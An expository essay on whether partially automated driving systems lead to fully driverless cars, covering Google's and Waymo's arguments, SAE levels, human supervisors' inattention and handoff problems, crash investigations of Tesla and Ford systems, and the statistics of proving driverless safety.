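# Whether partial automation is a necessary step towards full automation

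## What the claim says and what counts as partial automation

Partial automation means that a machine does part of a task, or does all of it while a person must watch and correct it. Full automation means that a system does the whole task, within stated limits, and no person is responsible for catching its errors as they happen. Many people expect partial automation to develop into full automation, with a machine starting as an assistant, then working under supervision, and finally working alone. This expectation also shapes plans for software, especially for coding agents, which are AI systems that plan, write, run and revise code over many steps. But the best-documented argument about it concerns cars, because companies have invested large sums on both sides.

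Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving car project, rejected what he called the conventional wisdom in a 2015 TED talk, *How a driverless car sees the road*. On that view, carmakers would keep improving their driver-assistance systems, which steer, brake or accelerate while the human driver stays responsible, until these turned into self-driving cars. He compared this to thinking that hard practice at jumping would one day let him fly. The project, which later became the company Waymo, referred readers to the talk in *Scenes from the street, June 2015* (2015) to explain why it was building a fully self-driving vehicle. In January 2021 Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, made the same argument against Tesla. According to Bloomberg's *Tesla's Autopilot Won't Achieve Full Autonomy, Waymo CEO Says* (2021), he called it "a misconception" that a company could keep developing an assistance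 system until one day it could "magically jump" to full autonomy.

Urmson had three reasons. The first was how people behaved at the wheel. Google had lent its cars to a hundred employees in 2013, on condition that they paid attention, and did not like what it saw them doing. The second was how each kind of system has to handle uncertainty. When a pedestrian may or may not be about to step into the road, an assistance system must not brake, because nobody will buy a car that stops at random, whereas a self-driving car can slow down and get a better view. The third was how often each system has to be right. American drivers make a mistake that leads to a crash about once in 100,000 miles, so an assistance system has to do the right thing about that often. A self-driving system makes about ten decisions a second, or roughly 1,000 a mile, which is 100 million times as often.

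That number is less impressive than it looks, because the assistance system in Urmson's comparison is emergency braking, which does nothing until the driver errs. A system that steers a car down a motorway for an hour also makes decisions many times a second, and Tesla was preparing to sell a system of this kind. Counting decisions also treats the thousandth choice to stay in lane as if it were as hard as the first. Urmson later added an engineering reason in a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, which Chunka Mui described in Insurance Thought Leadership's *When Will the Driverless Car Arrive?*. He argued that designers must at some point stop counting on a human to take control, and that companies that improve their assistance systems step by step will by then have chosen technologies that make this hard.

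Carmakers mostly took the other side, though less firmly than the jumping comparison suggests. Lienert and White reported for Reuters in 2015 that General Motors, Volkswagen and Tesla were bringing automation to market in stages. *Different paths could lead to autonomous cars* (Mchugh, 2016) reported from the Geneva motor show that Dieter Zetsche, the head of Daimler, saw two paths. On the evolutionary path, more and more assistance systems "kind of automatically lead" to a fully autonomous car. On the revolutionary path, cars drive themselves from the start, but only in restricted areas, which companies then enlarge. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Automakers and Silicon Valley have competing visions for self-driving cars* (2015), David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety argued for going slowly because a technology that fails after being pushed too far ahead could set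 back the whole field.

Elon Musk had different reasons for selling partial autonomy at Tesla. The most important, he wrote in *Master Plan, Part Deux* (2016), was that it already made driving safer when people used it correctly, so holding it back would be wrong. That reason applies whether or not partial autonomy leads to full autonomy. But Musk also planned to reach self-driving through "massive fleet learning" from customers' cars. He expected worldwide regulatory approval to require about 6 billion miles, and he put Tesla's rate at the time at just over 3 million miles a day, at which 6 billion would take about five and a half years. Google's test cars drove a little over two million miles in all of Urmson's time there, according to Insurance Thought Leadership. In early 2021, when Krafcik gave his interview, Musk was "extremely confident", according to the car-news site Carscoops, that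 Tesla would offer customers a fully autonomous function in some areas that year.

### The SAE levels

Both camps describe their systems using the same scale, which SAE International, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards, first issued in 2014. The 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, sorts features into six levels by which parts of driving the system does and which a person does. The levels differ mainly in who watches the road and who takes over when the system cannot continue.

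| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | A car whose only aid is automatic emergency braking |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver | Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | A motorway assistant that both steers and keeps its distance |
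| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A person, when the system asks | A feature that drives in slow freeway traffic jams |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System | A driverless shuttle on a set route around a university campus |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | A car that can make any road trip an ordinary driver could |

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, according to the American road-safety regulator, cited in *Tesla's Autopilot won't reach fully autonomy* (Lye, 2021). For everything up to that level, the glossary *Driving Automation Definitions* has a good rule of thumb: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". At Level 3, the person may look away but must respond in good time to a request to take over. At Level 4, the system handles its own failures, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder and switching on the hazard lights,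 and the person is a passenger. The roles are the same at Level 5, but the system is no longer limited to an "operational design domain", the places, speeds, weather and times for which it was designed.

SAE says its levels are names rather than ranks, and imply nothing about merit, technical sophistication or "order of deployment", although the numbering suggests a sequence. It was less careful at first. Its 2014 leaflet, *Automated Driving*, states on one side that the levels "imply no particular order of market introduction", and on the other promises distinctions "for a step-wise progression through the levels". Researchers have since drawn up similar scales for AI agents.

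The levels don't rank systems by difficulty either. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades on courses enclosed by barriers. SAE International points out that operating at Level 3 on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is much harder. A claim about what full automation requires must therefore specify an operating domain, which in debates about driverless cars is public roads.

### Three ways of being partial

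SAE admits that its scale combines two separate things, the division of roles between person and machine and the conditions under which the machine plays its role. It helps here to split the roles further, into the machine's share of the task and its need for supervision. A system can be partial in either of these or in its operating domain, and a vehicle that is partial in one respect can be complete in another.

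Take a car that keeps itself in lane on a motorway. It does only a share of the task, since the driver still controls the speed and looks out for hazards, and the driver supervises it throughout. Its domain, on the other hand, can be very broad, covering more or less any road with clear markings. (Strictly, SAE counts only systems that steer continuously. One that nudges the car back when it drifts falls outside the classification, as does the emergency braking in Urmson's comparison.)

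A test car with a safety driver, a trained employee who sits at the wheel and takes over when necessary, does the whole driving task. Its automation is partial because a person supervises it, and usually also because it operates only in a limited domain. SAE classifies such a car by what its makers intend for the finished product, so a Level 4 design remains Level 4 with a test driver in the seat, and calling it Level 2 for that reason is a mistake. This rule makes sense for a classification, but it means that two cars can look the same, each with a person watching a machine drive, and have different levels because only one manufacturer plans to remove the person. The level therefore doesn't show whether a company's system went through a supervised stage.

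A robotaxi that operates in only one city does the whole driving task without human supervision, so it is partial only in its operating domain. The limits of its service area may reflect what the technology can handle, but SAE notes that they may also reflect where the company expects to make money or how much risk it will accept. A small service area therefore does not prove that the system is weak.

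SAE would not call this robotaxi "full automation", a term it reserves for Level 5, because a person who cannot drive still could not use it to go everywhere that drivers go. That is a fair point about mobility, but Urmson and the carmakers disagreed about removing the person who catches the machine's mistakes, and the robotaxi has no such person. Level 3 is harder to classify because it still needs someone ready to take over, even though that person doesn't have to watch the road.

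*Automated and Autonomous Driving* (International Transport Forum, 2015) describes two strategies, "something everywhere" and "everything somewhere", and calls both incremental. Traditional carmakers generally chose the first and gave the driver steadily less to do. New entrants chose the second, which gradually expands the domain in which the car drives itself. The report gives the example of a hypothetical developer who starts in good weather, at neighbourhood speeds, on one carefully mapped route inside a corporate campus, then expands to selected streets nearby, a handful of other towns, and later faster roads.

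On all three axes, there is a further distinction between partial systems that customers buy and those that exist only inside a development programme. When the system is a product, very large numbers of ordinary owners supervise it, and the company earns money from a stage that it need never end. In a development programme, employees supervise a few cars, and the stage only costs money. Urmson objected to the product, but his own project put people behind the wheel and told them to pay attention. The International Transport Forum observed in 2015 that prototypes of highly automated cars ran with a driver ready to take control. According to Carscoops, Waymo rejected a system that goes on and off while a human driver stands by, because it thought this unsafe. Whether Waymo skipped partial automation therefore depends on which of the two kinds is meant.

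### Three versions of the claim

In the remarks above, Zetsche and Krafcik disagreed about whether partial automation is *sufficient* for full automation, not whether it is necessary. On Zetsche's evolutionary view, adding more and more assistance eventually produces a driverless car. Krafcik denied this. Even if he is right, a company may still need to build an assistance product first, but it would need something else as well.

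Being necessary is also different from being helpful. Children need water to learn to swim. Armbands help many of them, but a single child who learned without armbands proves that they are not necessary. Finding out whether armbands help would require comparing children who wore them with similar children who did not. Even if every child at a pool wore armbands, that would not prove much, since the pool might require them.

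The product version of the claim, that a partial system sold to users must come before full automation, is the strictest. A single company that carries the public on open roads with nobody at the wheel, and has never sold a driver-assistance system, would count against it. A defender could reply that partial products did come first for the industry as a whole. Mercedes-Benz introduced adaptive cruise control in 1999 and Nissan introduced lane-keeping in 2001, according to The Christian Science Monitor, while Google's project began only in 2009. But the defender would also have to show that the newcomer depended on something those products had made available, such as cheap sensors or experienced suppliers, and could not have got it otherwise.

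The supervision version is the weaker claim that people must watch the system do the task for some period, even if only in testing. A system that went into service without such a period, for example after being trained and tested only in simulation, would be a counterexample. This is conceivable, since Google's simulators were already covering three million miles a day when Urmson gave his talk. But the claim is hard to refute or confirm, because any careful company will keep someone at the wheel of an untried car, and regulators may require it. Nearly every system would therefore go through a supervised stage, whether or not it needed one. It also matters whether supervision is needed for the system to learn from people's corrections or for people to find out whether the system is safe.

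On the speed version of the claim, full automation does not require a partial stage but comes sooner with one. Musk's billions of miles and Zuby's worry about a failure that sets everyone back both support this version. No single case can refute it, because testing it requires comparing companies. It would be weakened if companies that sold driver assistance reached driverless service later than companies that did not, from a similar start and with similar money. It would also be weakened if they got there only after discarding the assistance system and starting again, which is roughly what we would expect if Urmson's argument about the wrong technologies is right. Such comparisons will be rough, since the companies are few and differ in their sensors, budgets and operating domains. The results will also depend on whether a dozen driverless cars in one district are enough to count as success,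 or whether the service has to cover a country.

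## What happens to the human supervisor as automation improves

Urmson's first objection to driver assistance concerned the driver, and it can grow stronger as the automation improves. When a car drifts out of its lane every few miles, its driver holds the wheel and watches the road because she expects to have to steer. If a software update cuts the drifting to once a month, she has nothing to do for hours at a time. Her mind wanders, and after a week or two she answers a message. Nothing bad happens, so she does it again. When the car does fail, she has to notice, look up, work out where the other cars are, and choose and carry out a response, perhaps within two seconds. Engineers call this return of control from the machine to a person the handoff. The driver has become worse at it, and that may outweigh the improvement in the car.

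### Bainbridge's ironies

Psychologists knew about this problem long before anyone sold a car that could steer itself. Lisanne Bainbridge, of University College London, studied people who ran industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she wrote that designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the role, but still leave the operator whatever tasks they cannot work out how to automate. Usually that means watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

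In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to monitoring automated systems. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information that rarely changes. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, a plant installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than the operator, who therefore cannot check those decisions as they happen.

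Taking over is harder still, because manual skills fade without practice. An operator who was once experienced may be a beginner again by the time he has to step in, when something unusual has gone wrong and the job calls for more skill than average. He also lacks a picture of what is going on. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for its current state, but a person who must act at once has no time for that. Car buyers usually get only an owner's manual, yet Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

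The half-hour limit on watching a steady dial may not carry over exactly to driving, because the view through a windscreen changes all the time and may be easier to watch. But a driver also has much less time to respond than a plant operator. Bainbridge accepted manual shutdown for plants that could be left alone for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. Where shutting down was simple and cheap, she recommended doing it automatically. A Level 4 car that pulls onto the shoulder roughly follows this advice, whereas a Level 2 car relies on its driver.

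### Google's employee trial

Google ran into the same problem when it tried to turn its early software into a product. According to Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), the project began lending Lexus cars to Google employees from outside the team in the autumn of 2012. These volunteers drove to the freeway, merged manually, settled into one lane and switched the system on. They had promised in writing to pay constant attention and be ready to take over at any moment, and they knew they were on camera. In a speech at the Frankfurt motor show, published by Waymo (2019), Krafcik said that the company had planned to sell a hands-off system for freeways, known internally as "AutoPilot". It recruited dozens of people with long commutes (Urmson had spoken of a hundred) and warned them that anyone who broke the rules would lose the car.

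When Google tested an autopilot driving feature, cameras showed one person texting and another putting on make-up and curling her eyelashes. One driver turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone from, and another fell asleep. Krafcik said the video of the sleeping driver led Google to end the project after a few weeks of testing. A couple of days after the nap, the company decided to work only on technology that needed no human intervention, according to the Reuters report *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017).

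The volunteers had loved the system. One woman said she suddenly had the energy to exercise and cook dinner for her family, because fighting traffic no longer exhausted her. This benefit and the behaviour that alarmed the engineers probably both arose because people had stopped doing the tiring work of driving. Google considered ways to keep them engaged, but suspected that this might be as hard as getting a car to drive itself. It also wanted to carry people who cannot drive at all, which would have been a reason for its decision even if every volunteer had watched the road.

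Accounts of the trial differ on dates and speeds. According to Waymo's 2015 post, it started in autumn 2012, while Dave reported that the filming took place in 2013, and Krafcik said "early 2013". These dates are consistent if the lending began in the autumn and the worst videos were filmed a few months later, though that is longer than Krafcik's "few weeks". Dave gave a maximum speed of 56 mph, which is the 90 km/h that Krafcik later gave for the sleeping driver. The 65 mph figure is from the search for the laptop, so Dave's maximum probably covered only the clips that Waymo showed to reporters.

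A more serious weakness is that these are anecdotes. Waymo has described a handful of striking cases, but has not said how many volunteers behaved badly or how the same people behaved in their own cars, where drivers also text and put on make-up. It first showed the videos in 2017, when other companies were selling the kind of product it had given up. The trial shows that promises and cameras did not keep everyone attentive, but it cannot show how much less attentive people became.

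The 2015 post also cites two studies of how long a handoff takes. Researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute found that drivers needed between five and eight seconds to regain control safely. In a study by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, some participants took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control. A car at 65 mph covers about 95 feet a second, so five seconds is roughly 480 feet, eight seconds is 760 feet, and 17 seconds is 1,620 feet, or three-tenths of a mile. Those 17 seconds are the slow end of the range, not a typical driver. But the NHTSA time runs from an alert, and an assistance system that fails to detect a stopped lorry gives no alert about it. (Level 3 cars, by contrast, have to ask.)

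### When a better system gives a worse result

Simple arithmetic shows when inattention cancels out an improvement in the machine. Let *f* be the number of failures per mile that would cause harm if nobody stepped in, and *c* the share of them that the human catches. Then

uncaught failures per mile = *f* × (1 − *c*)

The figures in this table are invented to show how the formula behaves.

| Case | System fails once per | Share the human catches | Uncaught failures per million miles |
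|---|---|---|---|
| Early system, alert driver | 1,000 miles | 99.9% | 1 |
| Better system, equally alert driver | 10,000 miles | 99.9% | 0.1 |
| Better system, inattentive driver | 10,000 miles | 98% | 2 |
| Far better system, driver never looks | 10 million miles | 0% | 0.1 |

In the third case the machine is ten times as reliable as in the first, but the car is twice as dangerous because the driver misses one failure in 50 instead of one in 1,000. If she missed one in 100, the two changes would cancel out. So when drivers pay less attention to a better system, the car becomes more dangerous only if the share of failures they miss grows by a larger factor than the failures decline. In the last row nobody is watching, yet the car is safer than the early system was with an alert driver. The danger is therefore greatest somewhere in the middle, where the machine is reliable enough that people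 stop watching but not reliable enough to drive safely without them.

The formula leaves out several factors. The share of failures that a driver catches depends on the kind of failure as well as on the driver, since a car that drifts slowly towards the verge gives more time to react than one heading for a stationary vehicle. Engineers may also remove the failures that are easy to catch first, so an equally attentive driver would catch a smaller share of those that remain. A driver who takes over unnecessarily or clumsily can also cause a crash that the machine would have avoided.

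### Drivers in ordinary use

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have measured drivers' attention more carefully than Google did, by lending people cars for a month and filming them. In the first study, ten drivers used a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. After a month, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These are the corrected figures from IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). The researchers had found errors in their video coding and went through all the Volvo footage again.

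*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analysed 29 drivers around Boston, who each used Volvo's partial automation system, Pilot Assist, for four weeks. Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the study, which divided the drivers into three groups. After the first update the automatic steering cut out less often, and after the second the warnings to hold the wheel were more urgent. The two groups that drove before the second update were more likely to be distracted while using Pilot Assist in the second half of the month than in the first. The group that drove after the second update was distracted from the beginning, for more than 30% of the time it used the system, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

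The data do not quite support the theory's prediction that drivers get worse as the car gets better. The researchers recruited the last group by its highway mileage, and trained it with more emphasis on the system's benefits and less on its limits. The middle group already had the improved steering, yet it spent 11.8% of its highway time on distracting tasks, with the system on or off, compared with 13.4% for the group before it. Reagan himself said the team could not be sure the differences had anything to do with the software. The studies do support the conclusion that people watch the road less with this kind of system than without it, and that for many of them this gets worse with use.

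The largest body of evidence on whether that leads to crashes comes from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. According to its *ODI Resume* (2024), the agency reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and set aside 489 because the data were poor, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise irrelevant. Of the remaining 467, 145 were departures from slippery roads, and in 111 the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering. In the other 211, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard. Thirteen of those 211 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

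The agency then worked out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in the 109 frontal crashes for which it had enough data. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. In a partly different set of 135 incidents, 82% of the drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, even though they had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were paying attention.

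Crash files will inevitably include many drivers who did not react, because drivers who brake in time never enter them. The 82% therefore does not measure what share of failures Autopilot drivers catch. NHTSA could not establish the crash rate either, because Tesla mostly received data only about crashes that set off airbags or seat-belt tensioners. Only 18% of the crashes that American police recorded in 2021 set off an airbag. How long the hazards were visible is better evidence. Five seconds is ample for a driver who is already watching the road, but it is at the bottom of the Virginia Tech range for one who has to return their attention to it.

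In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its cars with any version of Autopilot, just over two million by NHTSA's count. It conceded that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA criticized Tesla for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that did a great deal and was easy to switch on. It said other makers' Level 2 systems did not have this mismatch to the same degree.

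### Can the car keep its driver attentive?

That criticism suggests a reply to the whole argument. If Tesla was an outlier, inattention may come from poor design, and better monitoring and alerts could fix it. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* supports this reply. It reports that no partial system did well in every safeguard category, but at least one did well in each, and it concludes that the fixes were readily available. Drivers may also accept closer monitoring. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* reports that owners largely accepted a camera that checks whether their eyes are on the road, though their opinions are little evidence of whether it keeps them attentive.

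A month-long study of 14 people new to Autopilot tested the effect of alerts more directly. The car, a 2020 Tesla Model 3, sensed only whether the driver was applying some force to the steering wheel. If not, it showed a reminder, then sounded increasingly urgent alarms, and finally slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Over some 12,000 miles the drivers set off 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. IIHS reported that between the first week and the fourth, the rate at which warnings escalated fell by 64%, but the rate of first reminders rose by 26%. Around each reminder, the drivers also looked away and took both hands off the wheel more than before. They had learned how long they could wait and how little they had to do. The alerts mostly taught them to nudge the wheel every so often, which was what the sensor measured.

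In the Autopilot recall, Tesla enlarged its warnings, monitored drivers more strictly just after they switched the system on and when they approached traffic lights or stop signs off the highway, and introduced a one-week suspension for repeat offenders. In May 2024 NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) listed 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. The agency's test centre had also found that covering the cabin camera made no difference to when the warnings began. The crashes show that the remedy did not eliminate any of the three kinds of crash NHTSA had identified. Without a mileage figure, they do not prove that it failed, since it may have prevented many others.

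Ford's BlueCruise tracks the driver's eyes with a camera. This should be harder to fool than a force sensor, but two fatal crashes in early 2024 showed how it can fail. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E with the hands-free system on hit stationary cars at over 70 mph, and three people died in total. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated both crashes, published its findings in March 2026. According to its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the driver in the San Antonio crash spent four of the last five seconds looking at the car's central screen. He glanced at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. These glances were too short for him to recognise a stopped car, but each reset the timer for the next warning. The car had warned him twice in the last half-minute, the second time eight seconds before impact,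 when he was about 880 feet away.

For the last five seconds before the Philadelphia crash, the camera recorded the driver as facing the windscreen, but she was probably using a phone. Investigators put a test driver in the same position, with a phone at the top of the steering wheel, and every time he looked at the phone, the system classified him as looking at the road. The driver's impairment and her speed, 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, also contributed to the crash, and Ford pointed to the alcohol in its response, as Shepardson reported for Reuters.

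Engineers can fix both faults. The European car-safety rating body Euro NCAP gives its top ratings only to cars that warn a driver who has looked away for a total of ten seconds in any 30, and the count resets only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The San Antonio driver had looked away for between 14 and 20 of his last 30 seconds, so a car built to that rule should have registered his distraction. It would also have to detect a phone held at the top of the wheel. It is less certain that another warning would have helped him, since he had just had two. Some carmakers doubt that cameras help at all, at least in systems that require hands on the wheel. According to Quartz, BMW said its tests had found no clear advantage in turning on the camera in such a car.

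Another remedy is cooperative steering, which lets the driver adjust the car's position in its lane without switching the system off. In a survey reported in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of such cars were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say that they would keep their hands off the wheel. These are self-reports, but there is a plausible mechanism. According to *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, people's gaze guides their hands when they steer, and automatic steering breaks this link. The study cites an experiment in which drivers who had been relying on automatic steering drove less steadily after they took over. The drawback, as the NTSB points out, is that shared steering holds the lane less precisely. It keeps drivers engaged partly by automating a little less, which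 is a step away from the driverless car that manufacturers eventually hope to build.

So good monitoring probably reduces the problem, but bad monitoring clearly leaves much of it in place. None of these studies measures the share of failures that drivers catch, which the formula requires, so they can't show whether strict monitoring would still be enough as failures become rarer. It would have to make up for lack of practice as well as inattention, because a driver who sees one failure a month gets little practice at catching them, even if she is watching the road.

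This danger is a strong reason to worry about selling partial automation, and it supports Google's choice not to. It is much weaker evidence about what full automation requires. People learning to drive are dangerous too, but we let them on the road because we know of no better way to produce competent drivers. A carmaker still earns money and collects driving data when its customers text at the wheel, and we need other evidence to judge whether either brings a driverless car closer. The danger could slow a company down if it led to recalls or turned the public against the technology, as Zuby feared, but we would have to weigh that setback against any benefits of partial automation.

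The problem is also less serious for supervision during testing. Safety drivers have the same limits as anyone else, and Bainbridge's half-hour limit applied even to highly motivated people. But a company can train its safety drivers, keep their shifts short, put a second person in the car and take the car off the road after a bad day. Google's commuters, by contrast, were on their way home from work and liked the system because it let them relax. People who review the work of AI agents may need arrangements similar to those for safety drivers.

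## How far apart assisted and driverless reliability are

A car with nobody at the wheel has to be far more reliable than one with a driver ready to correct it. Some people who build driverless cars think the difference is so large that the two are separate engineering problems. Brad Templeton, a software developer who writes about self-driving cars, argued in 2015 that driver assistance can work even if the driver has to make a few corrections an hour. A driverless car must need no more than one correction in decades of driving, or even lifetimes.

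An assistance system that needs one correction every 10 miles needs three an hour at 30 mph. Waymo (2026) equated 170 million driverless miles with 200 human lifetimes of driving, or 850,000 miles each, the figure Hawkins gave in his report for The Verge. Someone who drives about 14,000 miles a year for 60 years covers that distance. It is 85,000 times the 10 miles between corrections, so a developer starting from the assistance system would have to make it ten times more reliable nearly five times in succession.

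Both figures in this comparison are uncertain. One correction per 10 miles is only an illustration, and Fortune (2025) put Tesla at 724 highway miles per intervention, which would cut the gap to a factor of about 1,200, or three tenfold improvements. It also put Waymo at 17,311 miles per intervention on 2023 figures, about a fiftieth of a lifetime of driving, yet Waymo had been carrying paying passengers without a driver since 2020. This is probably because most interventions don't prevent a crash. A careful safety driver takes over as soon as she has doubts, when the car might have coped or merely stopped and blocked traffic. Miles per intervention can therefore understate how close a car is to driving alone. The factor of 24 between the two companies also doesn't measure the distance from assistance to autonomy, because their cars drove on different roads with different kinds of people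 at the wheel.

Driverless cars can also get human help, but they must almost never need a person to react within a second or two. According to Waymo's safety website, a Waymo car can contact a remote human agent for more information when it encounters something confusing.

### Counting in nines

Engineers often count reliability in "nines". A system that gets through 90% of miles without a failure has one nine, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. If it fails with probability *p* on each mile, it has −log₁₀ *p* nines, so each extra nine means a tenth as many failures per mile.

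For comparison, human drivers have a minor crash about every 150,000 miles and a police-reported one every 500,000, as Templeton estimated in a Forbes article of January 2026, excerpted in *Self-driving expert on statistics for Waymo, Tesla*. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

| Event | Miles per event | Nines per mile |
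|---|---|---|
| Correction of an assistance system (illustration) | 10 | 1.0 |
| Intervention in a Tesla on the highway | 724 | 2.9 |
| Intervention in a Waymo, 2023 | 17,311 | 4.2 |
| Minor crash, human driver | 150,000 | 5.2 |
| Police-reported crash, human driver | 500,000 | 5.7 |
| One failure in a lifetime of driving | 850,000 | 5.9 |
| Death on American roads | 92 million | 8.0 |

The rows count different things, so they are not successive stages in a car's progress, but they give a sense of scale. They also show why "as good as a human" is ambiguous, since matching people on minor crashes takes about five nines and matching them on deaths takes eight.

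Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, cited a standard rule of thumb in a March 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint: "every next nine takes 10x more". Taken literally, the rule means that a developer who wanted six nines of reliability (99.9999%) would spend 90% of the total effort on the last one. After reaching three nines, it would have done about 0.1% of the work.

The rule makes more sense if it is about how far a fleet must drive to find failures. It cannot be about money, since no company's budget grows a hundred-thousandfold. A fleet has to drive ten times as far, on average, to encounter a failure that happens once in 100,000 miles as it does to encounter one that happens once in 10,000. But once engineers have found the rarer failure, fixing it need not be ten times as hard, and one improvement to a model may remove many rare failures at once. Andrej Karpathy, who used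 to lead AI at Tesla, speaks of a "march of nines" in which each nine takes about the same amount of work. On that view, a developer that has reached three of the six nines it needs has done about half the work.

The disagreement over how to measure progress matters more than the exact size of the gap. Templeton complained that people see a car make 200 perfect drives in a row and think it is almost there, when it is only 1% of the way. That implies a target of 20,000 drives, with progress measured by the length of the failure-free run. Measured in nines, where each extra nine means a tenfold drop in the failure rate, 200 drives is a little over half the way to 20,000. Which measure is better depends on how much work the remaining nines take, and developers have published very little about that.

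### Showing that failures are rare

Templeton's 200 drives raise another problem, which is how little a clean record proves. Suppose a car has the same probability *p* of failing on every mile, and that what happens on one mile does not affect the next. The probability that it covers *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it has just done so, a high value of *p* is hard to believe, because a car that bad would probably have failed by now. By convention, statisticians reject the values of *p* that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

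(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and therefore

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* miles with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* per mile. The same formula works for drives, so after 200 drives with no failures, the car could still be failing on 3 drives in 200, or about one in 67.

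The classic application of the formula is to deaths. To show that a car causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 3/*n* must be no larger than that rate, so the car must drive about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If there is one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

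Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that the car is no deadlier than average. If it is actually 20% less deadly, it would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating this with 95% confidence. Small advantages take the most miles to prove because chance can easily produce a small difference between two counts of rare events.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticised estimates in the billions from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for relying on the normal approximation, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The warning is fair, but it does not affect the 275 million figure, which comes from an exact formula. It hardly affects the 11 billion figure either, because a fleet driving that far at the assumed rate would be involved in about 99 deaths, enough for the approximation to work.

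Less severe failures are much easier to rule out. Kalra and Paddock's test requires only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash. Showing that a car fails no more than once in a lifetime of driving takes three lifetimes without a failure, or about 2.6 million miles, which their hundred cars could drive in six weeks. A developer can therefore show before launch that its cars rarely make serious mistakes, but it cannot show by test driving alone that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (RAND, 2016) concludes that it might be impossible to measure safety accurately until a great many of the cars are already on the road.

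Fleets have grown since then. In March 2026, Dolgov said Waymo had about 3,000 cars and was driving over four million driverless miles a week. At that rate, 275 million miles takes 16 months, though 11 billion would still take about 50 years. By the end of June, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, which are miles on public roads with no human driver or safety driver in the car. It still considers this too few for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. For crashes that cause serious injury or death, it reports 95% fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, which works out at about three crashes instead of 58. The comparison is Waymo's own, but it uses crash reports that companies must file with the regulator, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

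By the same formula, a record of zero crashes of a given type shows that a car is safer than human drivers only if humans would have had at least three such crashes over the same distance. According to Waymo (2026), its cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta by the end of March without a serious-injury crash, whereas human drivers would have had about 1.2. A fleet as safe as those drivers would have had a 30% chance of the same record. Tesla's record of no pedestrian or cyclist hit in its first 3.1 million driverless miles is even weaker evidence, because Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had only 0.52 such collisions, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026).

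All of this assumes that the car stays the same, but developers regularly replace its software, and each new version could be worse than the last. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions because dividing them by version would leave too few for firm conclusions. Pooling is reasonable when a company improves its software in small steps, but it would be a poor way to judge a completely new system.

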